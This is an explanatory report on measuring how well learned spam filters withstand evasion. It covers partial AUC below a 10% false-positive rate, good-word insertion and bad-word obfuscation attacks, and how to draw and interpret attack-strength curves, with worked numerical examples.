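# Measuring the robustness of spam filters with attack-strength curves and partial AUC

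## What does robustness mean for a learned spam filter?

A learned spam filter is trained on a large collection of messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and it learns which words indicate each. Such a filter can do very well on collected mail but badly some months later, because spammers notice that their messages no longer arrive and rewrite them. A filter is robust to the extent that it still catches spam after the rewriting. To measure robustness, researchers train a filter and edit the spam in a test collection as a spammer might. They allow more and more edits and record how much spam the filter still catches without blocking much legitimate mail.

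### How a linear filter scores a message

These filters treat a message as a set of words. The developer chooses a vocabulary of n words; *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) used 20,000. Each message becomes a list of n zeros and ones, where xᵢ is 1 if the i-th word occurs anywhere in the message and 0 otherwise. This representation discards word order and repetition. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a harmless warning, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so a filter of this kind cannot distinguish them.

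A linear filter with Boolean features (features that take only the values 0 and 1) adds up one weight for each word that is present:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The bias w₀ is the same for every message. A positive weight pushes the score towards spam and a negative weight pushes it towards legitimate mail. If the score reaches a threshold, say 0, the filter marks the message as spam.

The learning algorithm determines how the weights are set. Naive Bayes, for years the most popular method for spam, estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A word ten times as common in spam gets a weight of roughly +2.3, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail gets roughly −2.3. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, the two methods in the 2010 experiments, instead choose all the weights jointly to separate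 the two classes in the training mail. These differences have limited importance for an attacker. Lowd and Meek observe in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that naive Bayes and logistic regression (which they call maximum entropy) optimise different criteria but both produce a set of weights and a threshold. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, also compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Its features are hundreds of yes-or-no tests, some for typical spam words and others for such things as malformed headers.

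### Two error rates and the ROC curve

At a given threshold, a filter's true positive rate (TP) is the share of spam it catches, and its false positive rate (FP) is the share of legitimate mail it wrongly marks as spam. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a filter that blocks everything has a perfect TP.

A filter might give four legitimate messages scores of −3, −2, −1 and 0.5, and four spam messages scores of −0.5, 1, 2 and 3. With the threshold at 0, it catches three of the four spam messages and blocks one legitimate message, so TP is 0.75 and FP is 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers FP to 0 without changing TP. Raising it further, to 1.5, lets another spam message through without improving FP, which is already 0. Lowering it to −0.7 catches all the spam, with FP back at 0.25. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TP against FP for all values of the threshold,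 so it shows every available trade-off between missing spam and blocking legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under the part where FP is at most 0.1. They use only this part because losing legitimate mail is the more harmful error.

Now suppose the spammers edit their four messages so that each score drops by 2, to −2.5, −1, 0 and 1. The legitimate messages keep their scores, so FP at any threshold stays the same. But TP falls at the threshold of 0.7, where the filter now catches one of the four spam messages instead of three. Evasion like this lowers the ROC curve, and a measure of robustness has to capture the size of the drop.

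### Good words and bad words

Spammers have two simple ways to lower a score. Good word insertion adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. Bad word obfuscation disguises words that are typical of spam, for example by writing "vi@gra". In the list of zeros and ones, an insertion turns a 0 with a negative weight into a 1, and an obfuscation turns a 1 with a positive weight into a 0.

Suppose a filter has a bias of −1.0 and these invented weights: "cheap" +1.2, "pills" +2.0, "order" +0.5, "now" +0.3 and "meeting" −1.5. It then scores a four-word advertisement as follows.

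| Message | Words changed | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pills, order now | 0 | 3.0 | spam |
| Cheap p1lls, order now | 1 | 1.0 | spam |
| Cheap p1lls, order now. Meeting | 2 | −0.5 | legitimate |

The string "p1lls" is not in the vocabulary, so it adds nothing to the score, but a human reader can still tell that the message is selling pills. The stray "Meeting" at the end looks odd but does little harm to the sales pitch. No single change would have been enough, because the largest weight is 2.0 and the score has to fall by more than 3.0 to get under the threshold.

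Counting changed words is useful because edits can make a spam email less effective. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, note that a spammer will not modify an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. A message with two altered words is still an advertisement, but one with two hundred may not be. The number of changed words is a crude measure of this loss, since it treats a misspelt brand name and an extra "thanks" as equally damaging, but it can be applied to any filter of this type. A filter that fails only after forty changes is harder to evade than one that fails after ten.

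### Why held-out mail cannot measure robustness

The usual way to estimate how well a filter will perform is to train it on part of the labelled mail and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits. Both methods assume stationarity, meaning that the mail a filter receives in use follows the same distribution as the labelled mail.

That assumption can fail even when mail changes for ordinary reasons. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of the word "hurricane", which may separate spam from legitimate mail very well in the training set but be missing from later mail. Statisticians call this concept drift and have methods for handling it. Spammers present a harder problem because their changes depend on the filter. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for concept drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but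 not as a function of the classifier.

Biggio and colleagues give two reasons why no collection of past mail can show how a filter behaves under attack. The spam in it may contain no evasive edits, and if it does, spammers made those edits to evade whatever filter was running at the time. Suppose the old filter gave "invoice" a strongly negative weight and the new one gives it a weight near zero. Spam padded with "invoice" got past the old filter, but the new one easily catches it. The new filter therefore gets an excellent test result, but the test doesn't show how it will perform once spammers discover that adding "meeting" lowers its spam score.

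Testing a filter on later mail than it was trained on does not solve this problem. The 2010 experiments used TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 real messages from April to July 2007. The experimenters trained the word-based filters on the first 20,000 messages to arrive and tested them on the next 20,000. That split exposes a filter to some natural drift, but spammers in 2007 could not have designed their messages to evade a filter trained years later. The test score is a fair estimate only of how the filter does against spammers who have not yet reacted to it.

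Spammers can change their methods drastically in response to filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, describes how spammers in 2005 began putting their text in attached images, where filters that read words could not find it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat the software. Tests on mail from before 2005 could not have predicted these changes.

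Frequent retraining helps a filter keep up with spammers, but it does not remove the need to measure robustness in advance. The filter can learn that "p1lls" is a spam word only after enough spam containing it has arrived and somebody has labelled it. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) treats loss of performance over time as normal and describes gathering and labelling fresh mail as expensive. A developer choosing between two filters today also needs to know which one a spammer could defeat with less effort, which can't be determined from a retraining schedule.

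Researchers therefore simulate attacks. Lowd and Meek concede that spammers are unpredictable and that nobody can know a filter's true effectiveness before deployment, but add that one can still probe a filter, just as experts analyse the security of networks and cryptographic methods. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this a what-if analysis. The evaluator specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, applies the corresponding attack to the test mail, and measures how much worse the filter performs. The result is conditional. If spammers have a given level of knowledge about the filter and change up to a given number of words per message, the filter will still catch a given share of their mail. The simulation doesn't establish whether real spammers meet that condition, and a filter robust against one simulated attacker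 may do poorly against another.

### Evasion and tampering with the training data

In all these cases, the spammer acts after training and does not change the filter's weights. This is evasion, which Barreno and colleagues class as an "exploratory" attack. Their other class, "causative" attacks, covers tampering with the training data, now more often called poisoning. Their two sentences about watches show how poisoning might work. The spammer first sends the harmless version, and retraining makes the filter associate those nine words with legitimate mail. The spammer then sends the sales pitch, which gets through because the filter can't distinguish it from the harmless version. A spammer can also poison the filter in the opposite direction, by sending spam full of everyday words so that the retrained filter blocks normal correspondence.

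The rest of this report considers only evasion, by a spammer who wants to get spam delivered rather than legitimate mail blocked. The spammer's goal is to get spam through in general, not one chosen message. This restriction makes measurement much easier. Under evasion, the trained filter's weights stay fixed and the legitimate test mail keeps its scores, so any loss of performance comes from the edited spam. Under poisoning, each attack produces a different filter, and both error rates can change at once. In practice the two kinds of attack can mix, because a filter that retrains on incoming mail will eventually train on evasive spam.

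### A short history of the measurement

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. That paper models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for every feature change and a gain for every spam message delivered. The spammer disguises a message only when the smallest penalty for a successful disguise is less than the gain. The paper measures the filter's expected payoff against such a spammer, who knows all the filter's parameters. In 2005 Lowd and Meek used a more intuitive measure. With the false positive rate held at 10%, they counted how many good words a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter. They also varied the spammer's access, from guesswork with public word lists to test messages sent through the filter itself. Their companion paper of the same year, *Adversarial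 Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier, with a penalty for each feature that differs from the message the attacker would ideally send.

Globerson and Roweis varied the strength of the attack. They trained a classifier on unmodified data, deleted K features from each test example, and measured the error as K grew. On images of handwritten digits, K ran from 0 to 150 pixels in steps of 25. Their attacker could only delete features, which covers bad word obfuscation but not good word insertion. *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) restricted the ROC area to low false positive rates. It also described how far a filter concentrates its weight on a few words, which can be done without an attack. The 2010 study by Biggio and colleagues combines these ideas. It plots the restricted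 area against n_max, the largest number of words that the attacker may insert or obfuscate in one message, for three simulated attackers who differ in how well they know the weights. It also condenses Kolcz and Teo's description of the weights into a single number between 0 and 1. In 2014 the same three researchers published a general procedure, with an explicit model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and rules for building training and test sets to match. Spam filtering is one of its three worked applications, along with biometric authentication and network intrusion detection.

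## Why measure only the part of the ROC curve with few false positives?

A spam filter that blocks a tenth of its owner's legitimate mail is close to useless, however much spam it catches. Nine tenths of the ROC curve's horizontal axis lies beyond that point, so the area under the whole curve mostly reflects thresholds that nobody would choose. Biggio and colleagues therefore cut the curve off at a false-positive rate (FP) of 0.1. The argument for a cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

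### The cost of a lost message

A missed spam message briefly irritates the recipient. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, by Fawcett, points out that the harm from losing a legitimate message depends on its contents and on what the filter does with the mail it blocks. If the server deletes blocked mail, an important message can disappear without the recipient knowing. If the filter moves it to a junk folder, the recipient may still find it. But Fawcett also reports an objection from Ken Schneider, chief technology officer of the filtering company BrightMail. Schneider argues that once a filter catches even a little good mail, people have to start reading through the junk folder, which defeats the purpose of the filter.

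Nobody has a firm figure for how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to let a spam message through. Among the researchers Fawcett surveys, Androutsopoulos and colleagues tried ratios of 1, 10 and 100. The programmer Paul Graham counted the words of his legitimate mail twice, which amounts to a ratio of about 2. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being spam exceeded 0.999, which implies a ratio of 999. If the ratio is λ, blocking a message that is spam with probability p does less expected harm than delivering it only if λ(1 − p) < p, which means p must be greater than λ/(1 + λ). A ratio of 10 would therefore put the threshold at about 0.91.

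Even a modest ratio rules out most of the ROC curve. Let s be the share of spam in the incoming mail. With no filter at all, the average cost per message is s, because every spam message gets through at a cost of 1. With a filter it is

s(1 − TP) + λ(1 − s)FP

The filter is worth having only if this is less than s, which means that λ(1 − s)FP must be less than s·TP. If half the mail is spam and λ is 10, FP must be below TP/10. Since TP cannot exceed 1, any filter with an FP above 0.1 does more harm than having no filter. If λ is 100, the limit falls to 0.01. The limits rise with the share of spam, and both double when there are two spam messages for every legitimate one.

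### Definition and scale

AUC10% is the area under the ROC curve between an FP of 0 and an FP of 0.1:

AUC10% = ∫₀^0.1 TP(FP) dFP

A perfect filter has a TP of 1 over the whole range, so its partial AUC is 0.1. A filter that assigns scores at random blocks equal shares of spam and legitimate mail. Its ROC curve is the diagonal TP = FP, and its partial AUC is 0.1²/2 = 0.005.

The area under the curve can also be read as a probability. The full area (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* (2024) describes the partial area as the chance that both the spam message scores higher and the legitimate message falls within the chosen FP range. For AUC10%, that range contains the highest-scoring tenth of legitimate mail, such as newsletters and order confirmations, so AUC10% tests how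 well the filter separates spam from the legitimate mail that most resembles it.

Because a maximum of 0.1 is awkward to read, many authors rescale the area. Dividing it by 0.1 gives the average TP over the range, with 1 for a perfect filter and 0.05 for guessing. The other common form goes back to medical statistics, where McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, worked out how to estimate a partial area and its variance. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, a description of a software package for ROC analysis, credit her with a standardised version:

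½ × (1 + (area − min)/(max − min))

Here min is the area for guessing and max the area for a perfect classifier, which for AUC10% are 0.005 and 0.1. The standardised value is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, as with the full AUC. Robin and colleagues apply the formula to a medical scale with a partial area of 0.031 over the same range and get 0.637. The *roc_auc_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, returns the standardised value instead of the raw area when the user sets an upper limit on FP. A filter that scores 0.64 on that function is poor, whereas one with an average TP of 0.64 would be a good deal better.

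In *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers*, Kołcz and Yih (2007) compared spam filters using the area under the ROC curve up to an FP of 0.1, divided by 0.1. Biggio and colleagues credit this measure to Kołcz and Teo, who used it a little later.

### Three invented filters

The choice between full and partial area can reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose filter A catches 90% of spam at every FP up to 0.5 and all of it beyond that. Filter B catches 60% of spam up to an FP of 0.1 and all of it beyond that. The full AUC of A is 0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and that of B is 0.6 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.96, so B scores slightly better. But B catches more spam than A only at thresholds that block more than a tenth of legitimate mail. At any tolerable threshold, B misses four times as much spam as A. AUC10% correctly ranks A higher, with 0.09 for A and 0.06 for B.

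Suppose a filter C catches no spam until FP reaches 0.01 and all spam after that, perhaps because one legitimate message in a hundred is a sales newsletter that scores higher than any spam. The AUC10% of C is 1 × 0.09 = 0.09, the same as A's.

| Filter | Full AUC | AUC10% | AUC10% ÷ 0.1 | Standardised | TP at FP 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
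| B | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A is a good filter and C is worthless for someone who can tolerate losing only one legitimate message in a thousand, but if one in fifty is acceptable, C is perfect and therefore better than A. AUC10% doesn't distinguish the two filters because their averages over the range are equal, and both rescaled forms preserve ties. The tie depends on where the range stops. If the limit were 0.05, A would lead by 0.045 to 0.040, and if it were 0.2, C would lead by 0.19 to 0.18.

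Curves of real filters cross too, though less dramatically. *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (Yih, Goodman and Hulten, 2006) compared ways of training a filter on Hotmail messages labelled by volunteers. One method counted each legitimate message ten times in training. Another trained a first filter, discarded the messages it scored as clearly legitimate, and trained a second filter on the rest. With logistic regression, the ten-fold weighting did slightly better at higher FP, and the two-stage method did better at the lowest FP. Both beat ordinary training, and in the best cases they cut missed spam at a given FP by about 20% for logistic regression and 40% for naive Bayes.

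They explain that the first-stage filter gave "unsubscribe" and "click" strong spam weights, probably because a message without those words is more likely to be ordinary correspondence. In the second stage, most of the easy legitimate mail was gone, and the same words were less informative because commercial newsletters also contain them. A word can therefore raise the full AUC substantially but barely improve filtering at the thresholds people use, which is why the low end of the curve deserves separate treatment.

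### Other ways to summarise the curve

The most direct alternative is to fix FP at a tolerable level and report TP there. The organisers of the 2003 Data Mining Cup, a competition that included spam filtering, allowed at most 1% false positives, though Fawcett notes that they gave no reason for the figure. TP at a fixed FP is easy to understand and is what a mail administrator would want to know. But it depends entirely on one point of the curve. Filter C, for example, catches no spam at an FP of 0.9% and all of it at 1.1%.

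Comparing two ROC curves at one point can give a different result from comparing them over a range, as McClish's example shows. She compared curves for readings of head scans made with and without the patient's clinical history. As Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) recount in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the curves differed significantly at an FP of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%. Neither result is a mistake. Robin and colleagues observe that comparing curves at one point is equivalent to comparing partial areas over a very narrow range, so the decision is how wide the range should be.

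Carrington and colleagues object to partial areas for a different reason. The full AUC is both the average TP over all FP values and the average share of legitimate mail let through over all TP values, but the partial area reflects only the first. They propose an average of the two. Their objection is reasonable for medical tests, where either end of the curve may matter, but weaker for spam, where the operator limits FP first and then wants to know how much spam the filter catches.

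TREC, the evaluation campaign that produced the 2007 mail collection, reported several measures for its spam track. One was 1 − AUC as a percentage, which spreads out the scores of very good filters but has the same fault as the full AUC, because it puts filter C, at 1%, well ahead of filter A, at 5%. Another was the share of spam missed at an FP of 0.1%, which puts A ahead of C. TREC also reported a "logistic average" of the two error rates at the filter's own threshold, computed by converting each rate to log odds, taking the mean and converting back. A filter that loses 1% of legitimate mail and misses 10% of spam gets 3.2%, but so does a filter that loses 10% of legitimate mail and misses 1% of spam. Because it weights the two error rates equally, the logistic average is a poor guide for anyone who accepts that losing legitimate mail is worse than missing spam.

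Cost-weighted error takes this argument into account. If half the mail is spam and each filter uses its best threshold, A's cost per message is 0.05 whether λ is 2, 10 or 100. C's cost is 0.01 when λ is 2, 0.05 when it is 10, and 0.5 when it is 100, which is no better than having no filter. This is more informative than a tie, but the evaluator has to supply both λ and the share of spam. Fawcett argues that only the end user can judge the costs, and that the share of spam changes over time. In one user's mail over a single month, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%.

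Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte developed, deal with this by plotting cost against a quantity that combines the two unknowns:

s·cost(missed spam) / (s·cost(missed spam) + (1 − s)·cost(lost message))

It runs from 0 to 1. At a cost ratio of 10, the month's swings in the share of spam alone move it between 0.04 and 0.47, and Fawcett concludes that the best filter could well change within that range. TP and FP don't depend on the share of spam, because each is a share of one class of mail, so an evaluator can compute AUC10% without knowing how much spam a future user will get.

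Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, think that this independence can mislead. Their main concern is intrusion detection, where attacks are so rare that a detector with an FP of 0.01 still produces mostly false alarms. They also doubt that people can judge whether an FP of 0.001 is much better than 0.005. Their B-ROC curve keeps TP on the vertical axis but replaces FP with the share of alarms that are false:

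(1 − s)FP / ((1 − s)FP + s·TP)

Since s is uncertain, they draw one curve for each of several values. For a spam filter, the quantity is the share of legitimate mail in the junk folder. With a TP of 0.9 and an FP of 0.01, it is about 1.1% if half the mail is spam and 9.1% if a tenth is. This helps predict how tedious it will be to search the folder, but it is flawed as a measure of lost mail. If spam rises to 90% of the mail and the filter performs as before, the share falls to about 0.12%, even though the recipient loses just as many legitimate messages.

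### Few messages decide the result

All these measures are estimates from a finite test set, and at low FP they depend on a small number of legitimate messages. In the example with four spam and four legitimate messages, AUC10% depends on only one legitimate message, the one that scored 0.5. Three of the four spam messages score higher, so the estimate is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. If the legitimate message had scored 2.5, the estimate would be 0.025.

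Realistic test sets are larger, but the problem returns as FP gets smaller. A third of the TREC 2007 messages are legitimate. If the 20,000 test messages in the 2010 experiments had the same mix, about 6,700 were legitimate, and an FP of 10% corresponds to 670 messages, 1% to 67 and 0.1% to about 7. A threshold that blocks 670 of the 6,700 has a true FP between roughly 9.3% and 10.7%, with 95% confidence. For a threshold that blocks 7, the interval is about 0.04% to 0.2%, so the upper limit is five times the lower. If a threshold blocks none, we can conclude only that its true FP is probably below 0.045%, by the usual rule that zero errors in m trials gives an upper limit of about 3/m. These calculations also assume that the messages are independent, so the uncertainty is greater if the test set contains, for example, forty copies of one newsletter.

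A good reason to use an area instead of TP at 0.1% is that averaging over a range makes the estimate somewhat steadier, though still uncertain. Robin and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate this uncertainty for their medical scale. They drew new samples, with replacement, from the original 141 patients and recomputed the partial area 10,000 times. The estimate was 3.1% on a scale where a perfect test gets 10%, and the 95% interval ran from 1.6% to 5.0%. To compare two filters that have scored the same test mail, one can repeatedly resample the messages, recompute both areas and record the difference. Since the filters tend to misjudge the same messages, the difference can be more certain than either area alone.

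Wrong labels limit how accurately a low false-positive rate can be measured, however much mail is tested. Yih and colleagues found that their volunteers mislabelled very roughly 3% of messages, and that most of the apparent errors at an FP of 3% or below were therefore labelling errors, not filter errors. The filter's real errors were typically on legitimate advertisements and only very rarely on personal mail.

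Kołcz and Yih later used the same Hotmail messages. A linear support vector machine had an average TP of 0.48 on them over the range up to an FP of 0.1, compared with 0.95 on a 2005 TREC collection with carefully checked labels. The two collections differ in more than their labels, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of label errors alone. But the filters also ranked differently, with improved versions of naive Bayes overtaking the support vector machine on the Hotmail messages. Kołcz and Yih suspect that methods like the support vector machine had fit the label errors.

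### Is 10% low enough?

An FP of 10% is too high for one person's mailbox. Fawcett saved about 12 legitimate messages a week in 2002. A filter with an FP of 10% would have marked more than one of them as spam every week. At 1% it would have marked one every eight weeks, and at 0.1% one in about a year and a half. Kołcz and Yih acknowledge in a footnote that personal filtering would need a much lower FP range than theirs. They chose their range partly because mislabelled mail and disagreement among recipients of the same message made lower rates hard to measure.

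Yih and colleagues give a better defence of including false positive rates that look high. The classifier they tested was one component of a larger system, which also used lists of blocked and trusted senders and many more features. They regarded false positive rates of several per cent as relevant to that component, especially when the system only moved mail to a junk folder. They say the complete system's rate was "substantially lower" but do not give it. On this view, AUC10% is for comparing text classifiers, not for predicting how much mail a user will lose.

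AUC10% is still insensitive to how a filter performs at very low FP. The range below an FP of 1% contributes at most a tenth of the total, and the range below 0.1% at most a hundredth. An AUC10% of 0.099, roughly what the filters in the 2010 experiments reached before any attack, could belong to a filter that catches 99% of spam at every threshold or to one that catches none until FP passes 0.1%. An evaluator could lower the limit to 1%, but on the TREC test mail the result would then depend on about 67 legitimate messages instead of 670. A sensible compromise is to keep AUC10% for comparing filters as the attack gets stronger and to report TP at 1% and 0.1% beside it, with confidence intervals, so that readers can distinguish a filter like C from one like A.

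## How is an attack-strength curve drawn and read?

An attack-strength curve plots a filter's AUC10% against n_max, the largest number of features (usually words) that a simulated spammer may change in one message. To get each point, the experimenter edits the spam in a set of held-out mail, then tests the filter on that set as usual.

### Drawing the curve

For a spam filter, the 2014 procedure of Biggio and colleagues comes down to six steps.

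1. Sort the labelled mail by date. Keep the earlier part for training and the later part for testing. In their spam example, the first 10,000 messages of TREC 2007 were for training and the next 10,000 for testing.
2. Train the filter on the unmodified training mail. The vocabulary and the settings of the learning algorithm must also come from this mail alone.
3. Score the test mail and compute AUC10%. This is the point at n_max = 0.
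4. Go through the test spam and change up to n_max features in every message, so as to lower its score. Leave the legitimate mail alone.
5. Score the edited spam, recompute AUC10% and plot the result.
6. Return to the original spam and repeat steps 4 and 5 with a larger n_max, until the area reaches zero.

The experimenter edits the lists of zeros and ones, not the messages. Nobody has to decide how to misspell "pills" or where to put "meeting", so a program can attack thousands of messages quickly.

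Step 4 applies even to spam that already gets past the filter, because AUC10% covers many thresholds and a message that passes at one may be caught at a lower one. A real spammer would have no reason to edit such a message, but the simulated spammer lowers every score as far as n_max changes allow. The same edited messages can then be used for the whole ROC curve.

With a linear filter, the experimenter can get all the points on the curve from a single pass. The best five changes to a message are the best four plus one more, so the program can make the changes one at a time and record the score after each. The order of the changes depends on what the spammer knows about the weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning models against attack, describes a similar shortcut for attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. The evaluator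 sorts the test examples by the size of that change and then moves a limit along the sorted list.

### Why the curve can only fall

The experimenter edits only spam, so FP at each threshold is the same at every attack strength. As the attack gets stronger, spam scores drop and TP falls, which moves each point of the ROC curve straight down.

The direction in which an attack moves the curve depends on which axis shows the attacker's samples. Biggio and colleagues also tested a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint, and plotted the share of genuine users it accepts against the share of impostors it accepts. The attackers are the impostors, so the attack moved the curve to the right. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors, a perfect copy of a face raised the share of impostors accepted to 10%, and a perfect copy of a fingerprint raised it to about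 70%, while the share of genuine users accepted stayed the same.

A larger n_max adds to the spammer's options without removing any. If the spammer uses them correctly, no score can rise, so neither TP nor AUC10% can rise. If a curve goes up anywhere, either the code has an error or the simulated spammer is making changes that raise the spam's score.

### How many changes does a message need?

The curve has a second interpretation, in terms of the number of changes that each message needs. Choose one threshold, and let N be the number of changes that bring a spam message below it. If the filter already misses the message, N = 0. As long as no further change raises the score, a message that gets through with N changes also gets through when the limit is higher. The filter therefore catches the message at strength k exactly when N is greater than k. If P stands for the share of test spam, then

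TP(k) = P(N > k)

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the curve for image classifiers in the same way, as the share of images for which the smallest change that causes an error exceeds the limit.

Adding up TP over all strengths gives the mean of N. The filter catches a message with N = 3 at strengths 0, 1 and 2, so that message counts three times in the sum, while a message with N = 0 never counts. Every message counts N times, and so

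TP(0) + TP(1) + TP(2) + … = mean of N

This assumes that every message can get through eventually. If some cannot, for example because the spammer can only add words and runs out of good ones, the curve levels off above zero and the mean is infinite.

AUC10% covers a range of thresholds, one for each FP value f from 0 to 0.1, and a message may need a different number of changes at each. Writing N_f for that number and integrating over f gives

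AUC10%(k) = ∫₀^0.1 P(N_f > k) df

Summing over k turns the integrand into the mean of N_f. So dividing the sum of the AUC10% values at all strengths by 0.1 gives the mean number of changes a message needs, averaged over the thresholds in the range.

Suppose a test set has twenty legitimate messages, the highest-scoring two at 2 and 1, and five spam messages with scores of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 6.5. Suppose also that each change lowers a spam score by exactly 1. With the threshold just above 2, the filter blocks no legitimate mail, and the spam messages need 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5 changes to get through. With the threshold just above 1, the filter blocks one legitimate message (an FP of 0.05), and the spam messages need 1, 2, 3, 3 and 6 changes. Each threshold covers half the range of AUC10%, so the area is 0.05 times the sum of the TPs at the two thresholds.

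| Changes allowed | TP at FP 0 | TP at FP 0.05 | AUC10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The mean number of changes is 2 at the higher threshold and 3 at the lower one, which matches the sums of the two TP columns. The last column adds up to 0.25, and dividing that by 0.1 gives 2.5, the average of 2 and 3.

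### Height, slope and the point where the curve reaches zero

The curve's height at n_max = 0, which is 0.09 in the table, is the result the filter would get in a conventional test. It need not be related to the curve's height at larger values of n_max.

The drop from one strength to the next shows how much of the spam needs exactly the higher number of changes to get through. Between one change and two, the area in the table falls by 0.03, or 30% of its maximum, because 30% of the spam, averaged over the two thresholds, needs exactly two changes. Where the curve is steep, many messages get through at about the same strength.

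The steepest part of the curve is not always at the start. Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, analyse a simplified filter with 300 features of equal weight, each present in 25% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail, independently of the others. The filter counts the features in a message and blocks it if the count reaches a threshold. The average spam message has 75 features, so with a threshold of 60, which gives an FP of about 1%, the spammer must delete 16 of them to get it through. By the normal approximation, TP is about 98% with no deletions, 92% after five, 84% after eight, 47% after sixteen and 13% after twenty-four. An evaluator who stopped at five deletions would conclude that attacks hardly affect this filter.

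Where the curve reaches zero, the filter catches no spam at any threshold with an FP up to 10%, because every edited spam message scores lower than the top tenth of legitimate mail. This is worse than guessing, which would give an AUC10% of 0.005. A lower threshold might still catch some spam, but it would also block more than a tenth of legitimate mail. In the 2014 spam example, the curves reached zero at strengths between 30 and 50 words.

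The zero point is easy to read but is a poor summary, because it depends only on the message that needs the most changes to get past the filter at the lowest threshold in the range. In the table, one message with a score of 6.5 keeps the curve above zero from three changes to five. In a real test set of thousands of spam messages, one very long advertisement full of spam words could extend the curve in the same way.

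A more useful figure is the strength at which the filter stops being good enough for its purpose. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes a minimum performance, or floor, that separates the strengths at which a classifier is functional from those at which it is not. It also criticises a measure based on the area under the whole curve for ignoring how people plan to use the classifier. For an operator who needs an AUC10% of at least 0.07, the filter in the table withstands one change. But someone has to choose the floor, and two operators may choose differently.

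### When two curves cross

If one filter's curve is above another's at every strength, the first filter is better against this attacker, however many words the spammer changes. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many words real spammers will change, which the simulation cannot measure.

Researchers draw the same kind of curve for image classifiers, and these curves often cross. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed them as a replacement for tests at a single strength. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested four neural networks trained against attack in different ways. When the attacker could alter each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, the network trained on attacked images did best, with an error rate of 38%. At 8/255 its error rate was 92%, the worst of the four. Yet 12 of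 the 22 papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed gave results for only one strength. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings were still unstable years later. When they varied the strength in one set of tests, 17 of 20 image classifiers moved at least five places.

Risse and colleagues also prove that checking a few selected strengths is not enough to compare classifiers. For any two separate sets of strengths, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better throughout the first set and the other does better throughout the second. This is less of a problem for spam filters because n_max is a whole number, so an evaluator can compute every point up to where the curve reaches zero.

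Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, found that the curves of different spam filters crossed. All the filters used SpamAssassin's yes-or-no tests as features. One was a single linear filter, while the others divided the tests among several classifiers and marked a message as spam if any classifier did. A spammer therefore had to defeat every classifier that caught the message. Before the attack, the single filter missed slightly less spam than the divided filters. After the spammer changed the outcome of one test, the single filter missed about 70% of the spam, while the divided filters missed between 35% and 45%. A comparison on unmodified mail would have favoured the single filter, even though it performed much worse after one change.

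### Hardness of evasion

In both of their 2009 studies, Biggio and colleagues also reported a single number called the hardness of evasion. They defined it as the expected minimum number of features an attacker must modify to evade the classifier, with 0 for spam that the classifier already misses. This is the mean of N at one threshold, and therefore the sum of TP over all strengths.

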